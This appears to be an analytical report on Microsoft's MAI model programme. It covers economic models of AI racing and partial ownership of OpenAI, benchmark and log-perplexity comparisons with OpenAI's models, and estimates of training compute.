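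Adding a fifth laboratory does not change these results, because Gan reserves 5% of computing power for safety and, with four laboratories, each already spends all the rest on research. This limit is artificial because Gan leaves out the income from serving customers. Real laboratories need that income and would use well under 95% of their computing power for research, so they could speed up when another rival arrives.

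Gan's first set of calculations also holds total danger fixed as laboratories join, provided they all do the same amount of research. When each laboratory instead adds its own danger, overall risk rises with the number of laboratories in all the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five, even if no laboratory races harder.

### A newcomer that trails

Most of these models treat competitors as equals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its assumption of two identical players as a limitation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows one of two firms to lead. In this model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge.

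When the danger is high enough, the firms can settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing". The follower races to close the gap, while the leader may slow down or stop until both the follower and safety knowledge catch up. Once the firms are level and safe, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If the danger is low, pacing doesn't last, because either firm would do better by racing ahead.

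The leader's willingness to wait depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, a leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows until its rival catches up and then races again, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore doesn't wait for a rival that will never slow down, but it does slow down if it expects the rival to keep to the pace of safety after catching up.

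A trailing Microsoft could therefore work very fast without making the leader hurry. In this model, it would also add no danger while it trailed, because only the most capable AI matters. That conclusion would be wrong if AI systems slightly behind the frontier could already cause a catastrophe, since each additional developer could then cause one. The model also includes only two firms, but in practice Google might pass a leader that waited for Microsoft.

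A trailing firm also matters more when the outcome of the race is uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the most capable team always wins if everyone's capability is public. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the leader's chance of winning instead rises with the ratio of its lead to the uncertainty about the technology. When neither side races, the leader wins 73% of the time if its lead equals the uncertainty and 95% of the time if its lead is three times the uncertainty.

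Gan used a similar rule to award the commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Under this rule, if five laboratories are level and a sixth is six months behind, the sixth has an 11% chance of winning, and the chance for each of the others falls from 20% to just under 18%. Gan chose the size of the head start's advantage to fit an assumed speed of racing, so being six months behind could reduce a laboratory's chances by much more or much less than this.

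In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, which resembles Suleyman's argument for staying just behind the frontier. They also found that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. By their reasoning, a close copy of the leading models might add more pressure to hurry than a different kind of AI would.

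How a newcomer behaves can matter as much as its position. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public project can make private firms more careful, and a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan found a weaker response. When one of three laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. This reduces the risk by only 27% as much as if all three followed the same rule. MAI might slow its rivals somewhat if it committed to a slower pace, but Suleyman's call for speed gives them little reason to expect that commitment.

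### Owning part of a rival

When a company takes customers from a competitor it partly owns, its stake in that competitor earns less. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) analyses such stakes by treating a share in a rival's profits separately from control over its decisions. Microsoft's stake of about 27% gives it a large share in OpenAI's profits.

Suppose MAI wins business that would have earned OpenAI $100 million in profit, and Microsoft makes the same profit on it. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits falls by $27 million, so it is only $73 million better off. If it wins the same business from Google, it keeps the full $100 million. The stake therefore reduces Microsoft's incentive to compete with OpenAI but not with Google. OpenAI has no comparable stake in Microsoft, so it has no similar reason to compete less with Microsoft.

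Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue makes the difference larger. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a service that costs either company $50 to provide. Winning that customer from Google earns Microsoft $50. If OpenAI had served the customer, it would have paid Microsoft $20 at the reported rate of 20% and kept $30 after costs. Microsoft's stake in that $30 is worth about $8. Microsoft would have received about $28 anyway, so it gains only about $22 by taking the customer from OpenAI.

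This applies only while another sale increases the total OpenAI will eventually pay. If OpenAI is certain to reach the cap on its payments, losing one sale only delays those payments. If we ignore the delay, Microsoft gains $36.50 by taking the customer from OpenAI, which is still less than it would gain by taking the customer from Google.

Microsoft also has an interest in how OpenAI and Anthropic fare because it rents them computing power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies profit from the AI developers they fund, both when their shares in those developers rise in value and when the developers buy computing power. If MAI took customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, those companies might rent fewer Azure chips. Microsoft would lose little while chips were scarce, because it could rent them to somebody else. In a glut, it would have another reason not to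 weaken OpenAI and Anthropic.

Partial ownership can affect research as well as sales. Shelegia and Spiegel (2023), in *Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, modelled two firms that invest in an innovation, where each profits only if it succeeds and the other fails. As one firm's stake in the other grows, that firm invests less because its own success would eliminate profits it partly owns. The other invests more because it is now more likely to be the only one to succeed.

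The size of this effect depends on how costly innovation is. Suppose each firm would have a 25% chance of success if neither owned part of the other. Ignoring any effect on prices, the model's equations imply that a 27% stake lowers the owner's chance to 22% and raises the other firm's to 26%. If innovation is cheaper and both start at 40%, the chances become 23% and 51%. In both examples, the probability that at least one firm succeeds falls slightly. But a part-owner also has less reason to undercut its rival's prices, which encourages the rival to invest and could reverse that fall.

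This restraint is weaker when there are other competitors, because much of what MAI might win would come from companies in which Microsoft owns little or nothing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, other competitors also weaken the stake's effect on safety. If Microsoft cares only about profits, a 27% stake lowers its enmity towards OpenAI from 1 to 0.73. With four other rivals at 1, its average enmity is still about 0.95, so the stake reduces its gain from cutting safety by only about 5%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by the winner to share its gains. Microsoft's stake works like such a promise from OpenAI alone.

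### Which assumptions Microsoft breaks

An entrant usually counts as one more team in these models, but Microsoft was already part of the race as OpenAI's backer and supplier. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually meant less risk. Under the contract that lasted until October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI were closer to one team than they are now. The MAI programme splits that team in two, though Microsoft still shares in OpenAI's profits and technology.

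Most models also assume that each laboratory keeps its discoveries to itself. Gan considered the opposite case, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research create a limited, one-way version of this. OpenAI gains less by hurrying to stay ahead of Microsoft if Microsoft can use the results, but it has as much reason as before to race Google.

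The same rights may give Microsoft an unusually early view of OpenAI's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's internal progress sooner, because a firm that abandons restraint has less time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other over time, which is more realistic for companies that release new models every few months than Armstrong's assumption that teams choose only once. However, Microsoft's early view covers only OpenAI, and other developers do not get the same view of Microsoft.

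Models that award a single prize to the winner also fit Microsoft poorly, because coming second would hurt it less than it would hurt a laboratory that had no other company's models to sell. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines what happens when a company that puts AI into products merges with a model developer. The combined firm no longer pays a licence fee, which gives it more reason to adapt the model to its products. But if it must use that model everywhere, it can't switch when a newcomer offers one that is cheaper to adapt. MAI gives Microsoft the benefit of having its own model, and Microsoft keeps much of its freedom to switch by continuing to offer other companies' models, so it can profit from building a model even if a competitor's is better.

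Microsoft trails the leaders, owns part of OpenAI and earns income from other companies' models, all of which should make its effect smaller than that of the extra competitor in most models. Its wealth should make its effect larger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and few newcomers could add as much computing power as Microsoft. None of these models includes a rich newcomer that trails the leaders, owns part of one and supplies chips to two.

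## How close Microsoft's models have come to the frontier

In most of the formal models, a newcomer matters more as it gets closer to the leaders. Microsoft got much closer between August 2025 and November 2026. By October 2026 it had a base model that predicted text slightly better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that summer. But OpenAI had released a stronger model by then, and Microsoft's general reasoning model still dated from June.

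### The first two language models

MAI-1-preview, which Microsoft began testing in public in August 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model, according to *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters limit how much it can store, and the parameters it uses for a single token, called active parameters, determine how much arithmetic that token takes.

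The best outside evidence about MAI-1-preview came from LMArena (now called Arena), a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When public testing began, LMArena ranked MAI-1-preview 13th for text, below models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

MAI-Thinking-1 followed in June 2026. It has 962 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion per token, according to its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*. Each expert layer has 512 experts and picks eight of them for each token. After the main pre-training run, Microsoft trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more science, mathematics and code. It then trained three specialist versions, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into a single model. Microsoft reported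 these scores:

| Test | Task | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 94.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 87.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 52.8% |

*Microsoft strikes out on its own* noted that MAI-Thinking-1 placed third on AIME 2025 in Microsoft's own comparison. That contest has 30 problems, so a model scoring 97% misses about one per attempt, and a better model can score only slightly higher. SWE-Bench Pro is more informative because even good models fail many of its tasks. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) described the model as "toe-to-toe" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on that test.

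Microsoft also had professional raters from the company Surge compare MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus, on 1,276 tasks that included single questions and longer conversations. The raters did not know which model had written which answer. They judged whether each response was helpful and advanced the user's goals, and they preferred Microsoft's model. In a test of that size, even a win rate of about 53% would be hard to attribute to chance, so a preference can be statistically reliable and still be small.

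Anthropic had released both of these Claude models in February 2026, about four months before MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft mostly compared its model with others of similar size, and claimed it was among the strongest in that "weight class". By then the frontier had moved to newer models. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a challenger to Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. By June, Microsoft had roughly matched good models from February on some tests, using a fairly small number of active parameters.

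### MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's own test

Microsoft announced its next base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October 2026 after 38 days of pre-training, as Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reported. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion per token, more than twice as many as MAI-Base-1, the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. Arena rankings aren't useful for base models, so developers measure how well these models predict text outside their training data.

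The usual measure is log-perplexity. If a model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its log-perplexity over N tokens is:

−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a passage probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.07. Raising e to the power of 1.07 gives a perplexity of 2.9, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

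OpenAI published its own scores on 22 November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI can do comes from this ability to predict text, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. A Japanese news article that reproduced the figures, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), reported that the test material is OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of training.

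Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on the same code, which OpenAI had let Microsoft use. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as placing MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He also gave a score for "MAI-1 Base", presumably MAI-Base-1. The table combines the two companies' figures, with OpenAI's dates taken from its chart.

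| Model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.893 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | February 2026 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.848 |
| **MAI-Base-1** | June 2026, in MAI-Thinking-1 | **0.878** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.828 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.783 |
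| **MAI-Base-2** | October 2026, end of pre-training | **0.819** |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

These figures support what Suleyman told staff in October. 凤凰网 reported that the OpenAI model in his comparison was the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and MAI-Base-2 beats it by 0.009. But that OpenAI model was no longer the company's best, because GPT-6 Astra had come out the month before with a score 0.036 better than Microsoft's.

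OpenAI's models gained a great deal between a score of 0.819 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, although the difference in perplexity is small (2.27 and 2.14). Notes on OpenAI's chart describe a useful programmer at 0.871, a cybersecurity expert at 0.828 and, at 0.761, a model that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki wrote that breakthroughs on unsolved mathematics problems began to come quickly once OpenAI used a model at about 0.76. If Microsoft trains MAI-Base-2 further as well as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, the result should resemble OpenAI's models of summer 2026 more than the ones that made those discoveries.

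Microsoft's scores can be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 nats per token, for a total of 200 nats. Another model with the same total cuts the passage into 200 tokens, so it scores 1.0 per token even though it predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.2 nats or 0.29 bits per byte. According to Faisal, Suleyman suggested that other laboratories might need to report their results per byte.

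The comparison with GPT-4 is less certain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for the change. The blogger also noted that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on. Differences as small as 0.009 are therefore less reliable than the gap of 0.058 between MAI-Base-2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

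The choice of test could also favour OpenAI. If OpenAI's models train on other parts of the company's code, they may have learned its naming habits and internal tools, which Microsoft's models would have to infer. On a neutral set of programs, MAI-Base-2 might score somewhat closer to the leaders.

### How many months behind

OpenAI passed MAI-Base-2's score of 0.819 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Assuming steady improvement between the two, one can estimate when:

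(0.828 − 0.819) / (0.828 − 0.783) = 0.2

OpenAI would have reached 0.819 a fifth of the way through those two months, about 12 days after the July model. That suggests late July 2026, a little under three months before Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. The lag is slightly more than three months if we count from the announcement of GPT-5.6 on 26 June instead.

Three months probably understates how far behind Microsoft was, because the OpenAI model was a finished product and the Microsoft model still needed post-training. If OpenAI takes two to four months to turn a base model into a product, Microsoft was five to seven months behind at the same stage of development.

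The lag was longer for models that customers could use. In mid-November, Microsoft's catalogue still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its model for complex reasoning. OpenAI's mainstream models had passed that model's base score of 0.878 around January 2026, so Microsoft's released reasoning model was about ten months behind on this measure. OpenAI had reached 0.876 in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, but its next few models scored worse. Counting from GPT-4.5 would make the lag 21 months, but that figure reflects GPT-4.5's size more than how far behind Microsoft was.

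These estimates cover only OpenAI. Anthropic and Google have not published scores on this test, so Microsoft could be further behind whichever company has the best base model. OpenAI's unreleased model, which scored 0.732, also shows that its public models understate its progress. Microsoft may have unreleased models too, though Suleyman had good reason to report the company's best score.

### What a base-model score leaves out

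OpenAI's history shows how much later training can add. Its models' log-perplexity improved only from 0.913 to 0.888 in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 had a worse base score than GPT-4.5. Over those three years, the models learned to work through long problems and became far better at mathematics and programming. According to thezvi, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

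In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this effect in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov fitted a linear equation to data on 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from the model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokenizer.

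Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the usual pace of progress (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) remained when log-perplexity was held equal. Post-training probably accounts for much of this.

Ivanov cautioned that these results might not transfer to the closed models of the leading companies. If they do hold for Microsoft and OpenAI, two companies with equally good base models could still end up with finished models that perform very differently. A company whose post-training methods were a year out of date would lose about 6.9 points, or roughly six months of progress at the usual pace. Microsoft AI released the first reasoning model it had trained from scratch only in June 2026, nearly two years after OpenAI's first, o1, so it may well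 have more to learn about post-training than about pre-training.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that OpenAI's test may exaggerate recent progress, since it uses code and newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov got nearly the same result whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material, so it is less likely that Microsoft's improvement from 0.878 to 0.819 reflects only better prediction of code.

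Log-perplexity can mislead even as a measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) showed that the model with the better score isn't always the more accurate one, because the score depends on how confident a model is when it's right as well as how often it's right. For example, if two models answer four questions with two possible answers each, one might give the correct answer a probability of 60% three times and 40% once, so it favours the right answer on three questions. The other might give it 99% twice and 45% twice, so it favours the right answer on only two. The second model still has the better (lower) log-perplexity, 0.40 against 0.61. The scores of MAI-Base-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol are close enough that either model could turn out to be more useful.

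### The November models and their prices

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released seven models and advertised them mainly on price. Microsoft AI gave these comparisons for the three that write code or look for security flaws:

| Microsoft's model | Compared with | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
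| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Higher | Under 2% per task |

GPT-6.1 Sol was a demanding comparison. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed it one point below GPT-6 Astra on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and two points below on its index for coding agents. The company's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reported that a task from the Intelligence Index cost $0.72 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra, and that no model cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol was as capable. So in coding, Microsoft had nearly matched an excellent, cheap model seven weeks after its release.

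The claim about Opus 5.5 adds less than the one about GPT-6.1 Sol, although it sounds more impressive. If MAI Code 2 costs 40% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% as much as Opus 5.5, then Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so Opus 5.5 users could already get most of the saving by switching to OpenAI's model.

A model with 98% of another's quality can also lag on the hardest tasks. If GPT-6.1 Sol solved 600 of 1,000 tasks, a model with 98% of its score would solve 588. The 12 missing tasks might be scattered at random, or they might be among the hardest, where a frontier model is worth paying for. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, Aleinikov (2026) pointed out a "cliff" in the Microsoft model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding benchmark, and questioned how much the claim that it costs 5% as much as Opus left out. A model can therefore come close to the leaders on one set of coding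 tasks and fall well short on another.

Microsoft's price advantage may not last either. In late September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had announced three months earlier, and cost 64% less per task. MAI Code 2 offered about the same saving over GPT-6.1 Sol, so another OpenAI release like GPT-6.1 Sol could erase Microsoft's price advantage within a few months.

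### Whether Microsoft got anywhere first

If Microsoft is only replicating other companies' work, its models should do nothing that those companies' models could not already do. The results so far mostly fit that prediction. MAI-Thinking-1 matched older Claude models, MAI-Base-2 performed close to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Microsoft described MAI Code 2 as slightly worse than its two main rivals. None of these models is known to have solved a kind of problem that no other model had solved.

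Microsoft's best claim to having reached the frontier is in cybersecurity. MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a benchmark for security work, at less than 2% of the cost per task. By the time Microsoft published that result, however, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model. Over the summer, Microsoft reported that the earlier MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, running inside the company's MDASH security system, led Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on the related CyberGym test at half the cost. MDASH may account for part of that lead.

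A very low price can give users something close to a new ability when a computer can check the answers. Suppose one attempt to find a flaw in a program succeeds 5% of the time. If a model costs 2% as much as a more expensive one, a user can make 50 attempts for the price of one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A rich laboratory could already have paid for 50 attempts with the more expensive model, so the frontier has moved only for users who could not, such as a hospital or a small software company.

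Microsoft's speech and image models have also ranked at or near the top. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that MAI-Transcribe-2, which turns speech into text, led two accuracy rankings, one of them run by Artificial Analysis. The image generator MAI-Image-2.6 placed second on Arena in the summer, 79 points above Microsoft's previous version. On Arena's scale, a lead of that size means voters would prefer the newer model about 61% of the time. In November Microsoft announced that the next version, MAI Image 2.7, had taken first place.

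These are real firsts in accurate transcription and attractive pictures, but they count for much less towards the frontier as defined here, which concerns general-purpose models. A better transcription model doesn't obviously help anyone build a more capable general one. Leading on price can take revenue from rivals and push them to release cheaper models faster, but it doesn't make an ability appear sooner. Cheap models could also speed up AI research if researchers use them to run many more experiments, though the leading laboratories have cheap models of their own.

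Other developers could also adopt Microsoft's methods, since its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 is unusually detailed. One finding concerns where to put the experts. Many models have an expert layer in every block, whereas Microsoft alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, in which every parameter works on every token. To compare the two layouts, its researchers trained models of increasing size and fitted a curve to their results:

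L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here L is the prediction loss, C is the amount of arithmetic or time used in training, E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and A and α describe how quickly the loss falls. Solving for C gives the amount the alternating layout needs to reach a given loss. Microsoft divided this by the amount the other layout had used to reach the same loss. Against one version with experts in every layer, the ratio was 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.73 for training time, so the alternating layout needed 6% less arithmetic and 27% less time.

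A saving of that size could help another developer, but it would show that Microsoft had moved the frontier only if a leading laboratory adopted the idea and finished a new model sooner because of it. There is no sign of that yet, and a leading laboratory may already have found something similar without publishing it. The saving also depends on how Microsoft's chips and software share the work, so another company might save less.

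### Built without a teacher, but not in isolation

Microsoft reported that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models. Microsoft AI also excluded text written by language models from the pre-training data and tried to remove any in the web pages and other sources it collected. In later training, the model learned to reason through feedback on its own attempts, without earlier exposure to worked reasoning. Microsoft did use self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own or its sister models' outputs, but that passes on nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

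This is a stronger claim to independence than many developers of cheaper models can make. Some AI-written text surely remains, because the training data include public web pages and code, where such text is now common and often hard to recognise. Microsoft had not published a full list of its datasets. But a model would learn far less from stray passages than from millions of answers collected from a stronger model, so they can't explain most of its ability.

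Using OpenAI's tokenizer makes Microsoft only slightly dependent on OpenAI. The tokenizer is a list of about 200,000 text fragments and rules for splitting text into them, and it contains no information about which fragment is likely to come next. Microsoft had built its own tokenizers that worked somewhat better, but chose OpenAI's because Microsoft's tools already supported it. Microsoft could use a different tokenizer in a future model, though it would have to train that model from scratch.

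Access to OpenAI's technical information, which Microsoft used in the private comparison that 凤凰网 described, matters more. Microsoft can at least learn from it how good a base model can get and how far its own models have to go. A team that knows a target is reachable can keep working on a disappointing run or abandon a weak design sooner. If Microsoft's researchers also see how OpenAI achieved its results, they can avoid some failed experiments, and testing the finished model would not reveal that they had this help.

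Microsoft also drew on its rivals' published research, though it did not train its models on the output of rivals' models. MAI-Base-1 follows Google's Gemma 3 in using five layers that process only nearby text for every layer that processes the whole passage. Its method of compressing data before sending it to the experts comes from Nvidia. Using published work is normal and doesn't make a model a copy.

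The lack of distillation is better evidence of Microsoft's future prospects than of its current position. Teams that independently train on similar text with similar methods tend to get models with similar abilities, so Microsoft could have built everything itself and still have produced what OpenAI already had. But a company that depends on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and may struggle to surpass it. Microsoft has shown that it can get within months of the frontier without distillation, so it would have a way to continue if its suppliers fell behind or stopped providing models.

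### Whether the gap is closing

Microsoft caught up a great deal between August 2025 and June 2026. It ranked 13th on LMArena at the start of that period, and by the end people preferred one of its models to a four-month-old Claude Sonnet. These results come from different tests, so they don't give a rate of progress, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain such a large change.

Since June the evidence has been more mixed. On OpenAI's test, MAI-Base-1 was 0.030 behind OpenAI's best model at the time when MAI-Thinking-1 came out in early June. The gap was 0.036 when Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra had widened it to 0.058 by late November. Microsoft's second base model was far better than its first, but OpenAI's best model improved by at least as much.

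Microsoft's lag behind OpenAI seems to have shrunk. MAI-Base-1 reached customers about five months after OpenAI's mainstream models had passed its score, while MAI-Base-2 was finished about three months after OpenAI had passed 0.819. Part of this gain comes from comparing the models at different stages, since MAI-Base-1 had been through post-training by June and MAI-Base-2 had not by mid-October. If Microsoft needs at least two months to turn MAI-Base-2 into a product, the lag at release will again be at least five months.

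Because OpenAI has sped up, the same gap in scores also represents a shorter delay. Between December 2025 and February 2026, its log-perplexity fell by about 0.009 a month, so a gap of 0.036 represented about four months of progress. Between July and September it fell by more than 0.022 a month, so the same gap represented less than two months. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind even if the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

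Microsoft's best case for having gained ground since June is in coding. In June it matched a Claude model that was about four months old, and in November it came within 2% of an OpenAI model that was seven weeks old. Microsoft chose both comparisons, and its progress may not extend to other work because MAI Code 2 specializes in coding. A general reasoning model built on MAI-Base-2 would be a better test of Microsoft's progress, especially if Arena and Artificial Analysis ranked it in the month of its release.

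## Whether the programme adds computing power or redirects it

Microsoft used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train the base model of MAI-Thinking-1, and probably between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ to pre-train MAI-Base-2. The second figure is close to what leading laboratories use for a model, but the run occupied few chips by Microsoft's standards, perhaps 1–3% as many as OpenAI rents from the company. Customers wanted more chips than Microsoft had, so someone else would probably have used the chips that went to MAI, though not necessarily another AI laboratory.

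### How much computing the two models took

For the base model of MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI reported 34.7 billion active parameters and a main run of 30 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, that run took:

6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Rounding the model up to 35 billion parameters gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Including the 3.55 trillion tokens used after the main run brings the total to about 7 × 10²⁴.

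Microsoft did the main training run on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. It lost 51 hours, a tenth of the run, to failures, restarts and slowdowns, so the run must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. Dividing the total operations by the number of chips and the number of seconds gives 4.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, about a sixth of its theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

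The estimate for MAI-Base-2 has to start from the hardware. Le Monde Informatique reported that Microsoft used 16,000 GB200s for 38 days in August and September 2026, which comes to 5.25 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. The number of operations depends on how fast the chips ran.

| Assumed speed per chip | Useful operations per second | Operations for MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for MAI-Base-1 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
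| 1.46 times as fast | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| A round, optimistic figure | 10¹⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |

The middle row reflects an engineering improvement by Microsoft that raised chip utilisation in the model's expert layers from 24% to 35%. The row is based on the assumption that the rest of the model sped up as much.

We can check these figures against Microsoft's usual practice. Its technical report gives a range of 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter for its main runs. For a model with 80 billion active parameters, that means 40 to 80 trillion tokens and 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The optimistic speed would imply 109 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as were used in MAI-Base-1's main run. About 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore a reasonable best guess, a little over four times the figure for MAI-Base-1.

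These totals leave out the experiments. Microsoft tests proposed changes on a "ladder" of smaller models, because an idea that helps a small model often helps a large one less. The six smallest rungs range from 365 million to 6.1 billion active parameters. Training all six takes between 4 × 10²² and 8 × 10²² operations at the 100–200 tokens per parameter that Microsoft uses for most tests of model design. That is about 1% of the main run for MAI-Base-1, so roughly a hundred such tests would use as much computing power as the run itself, and a laboratory may try far more ideas than that. Post-training also takes chips, and the largest reinforcement-learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 to generate attempts and another 768 to train the model on them.

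In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many of them took far fewer, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, whose remarks appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Before the disclosure, many outsiders would have called 3 × 10²⁵ operations small for a frontier model.

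As backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's figure includes post-training, whereas the estimate for MAI-Base-2 covers only pre-training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the biggest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Microsoft may therefore have used several times less computing power than the largest Claude runs while still matching some of the Claude models customers were paying for that year.

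### A quarter of OpenAI's compute

Suleyman told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power. 凤凰网 reported that the OpenAI base model was code-named "Spud". If Suleyman's ratio is right and MAI-Base-2 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, Spud took 1.2 × 10²⁶. The full range for MAI-Base-2 puts Spud between 0.8 and 2.1 × 10²⁶, which is plausible for an OpenAI model of early 2026, given what Anthropic has disclosed.

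MAI-Base-2 later scored slightly better on OpenAI's own test, so the first half of the claim has held up. The second half depends on confidential information about OpenAI's training, and Ehsan noted that the comparison came only from Suleyman's reported remarks. It isn't clear what Suleyman counted. The ratio would differ between operations and chip-hours if the two companies used different chips, and either figure would change if OpenAI's total included later training or abandoned runs.

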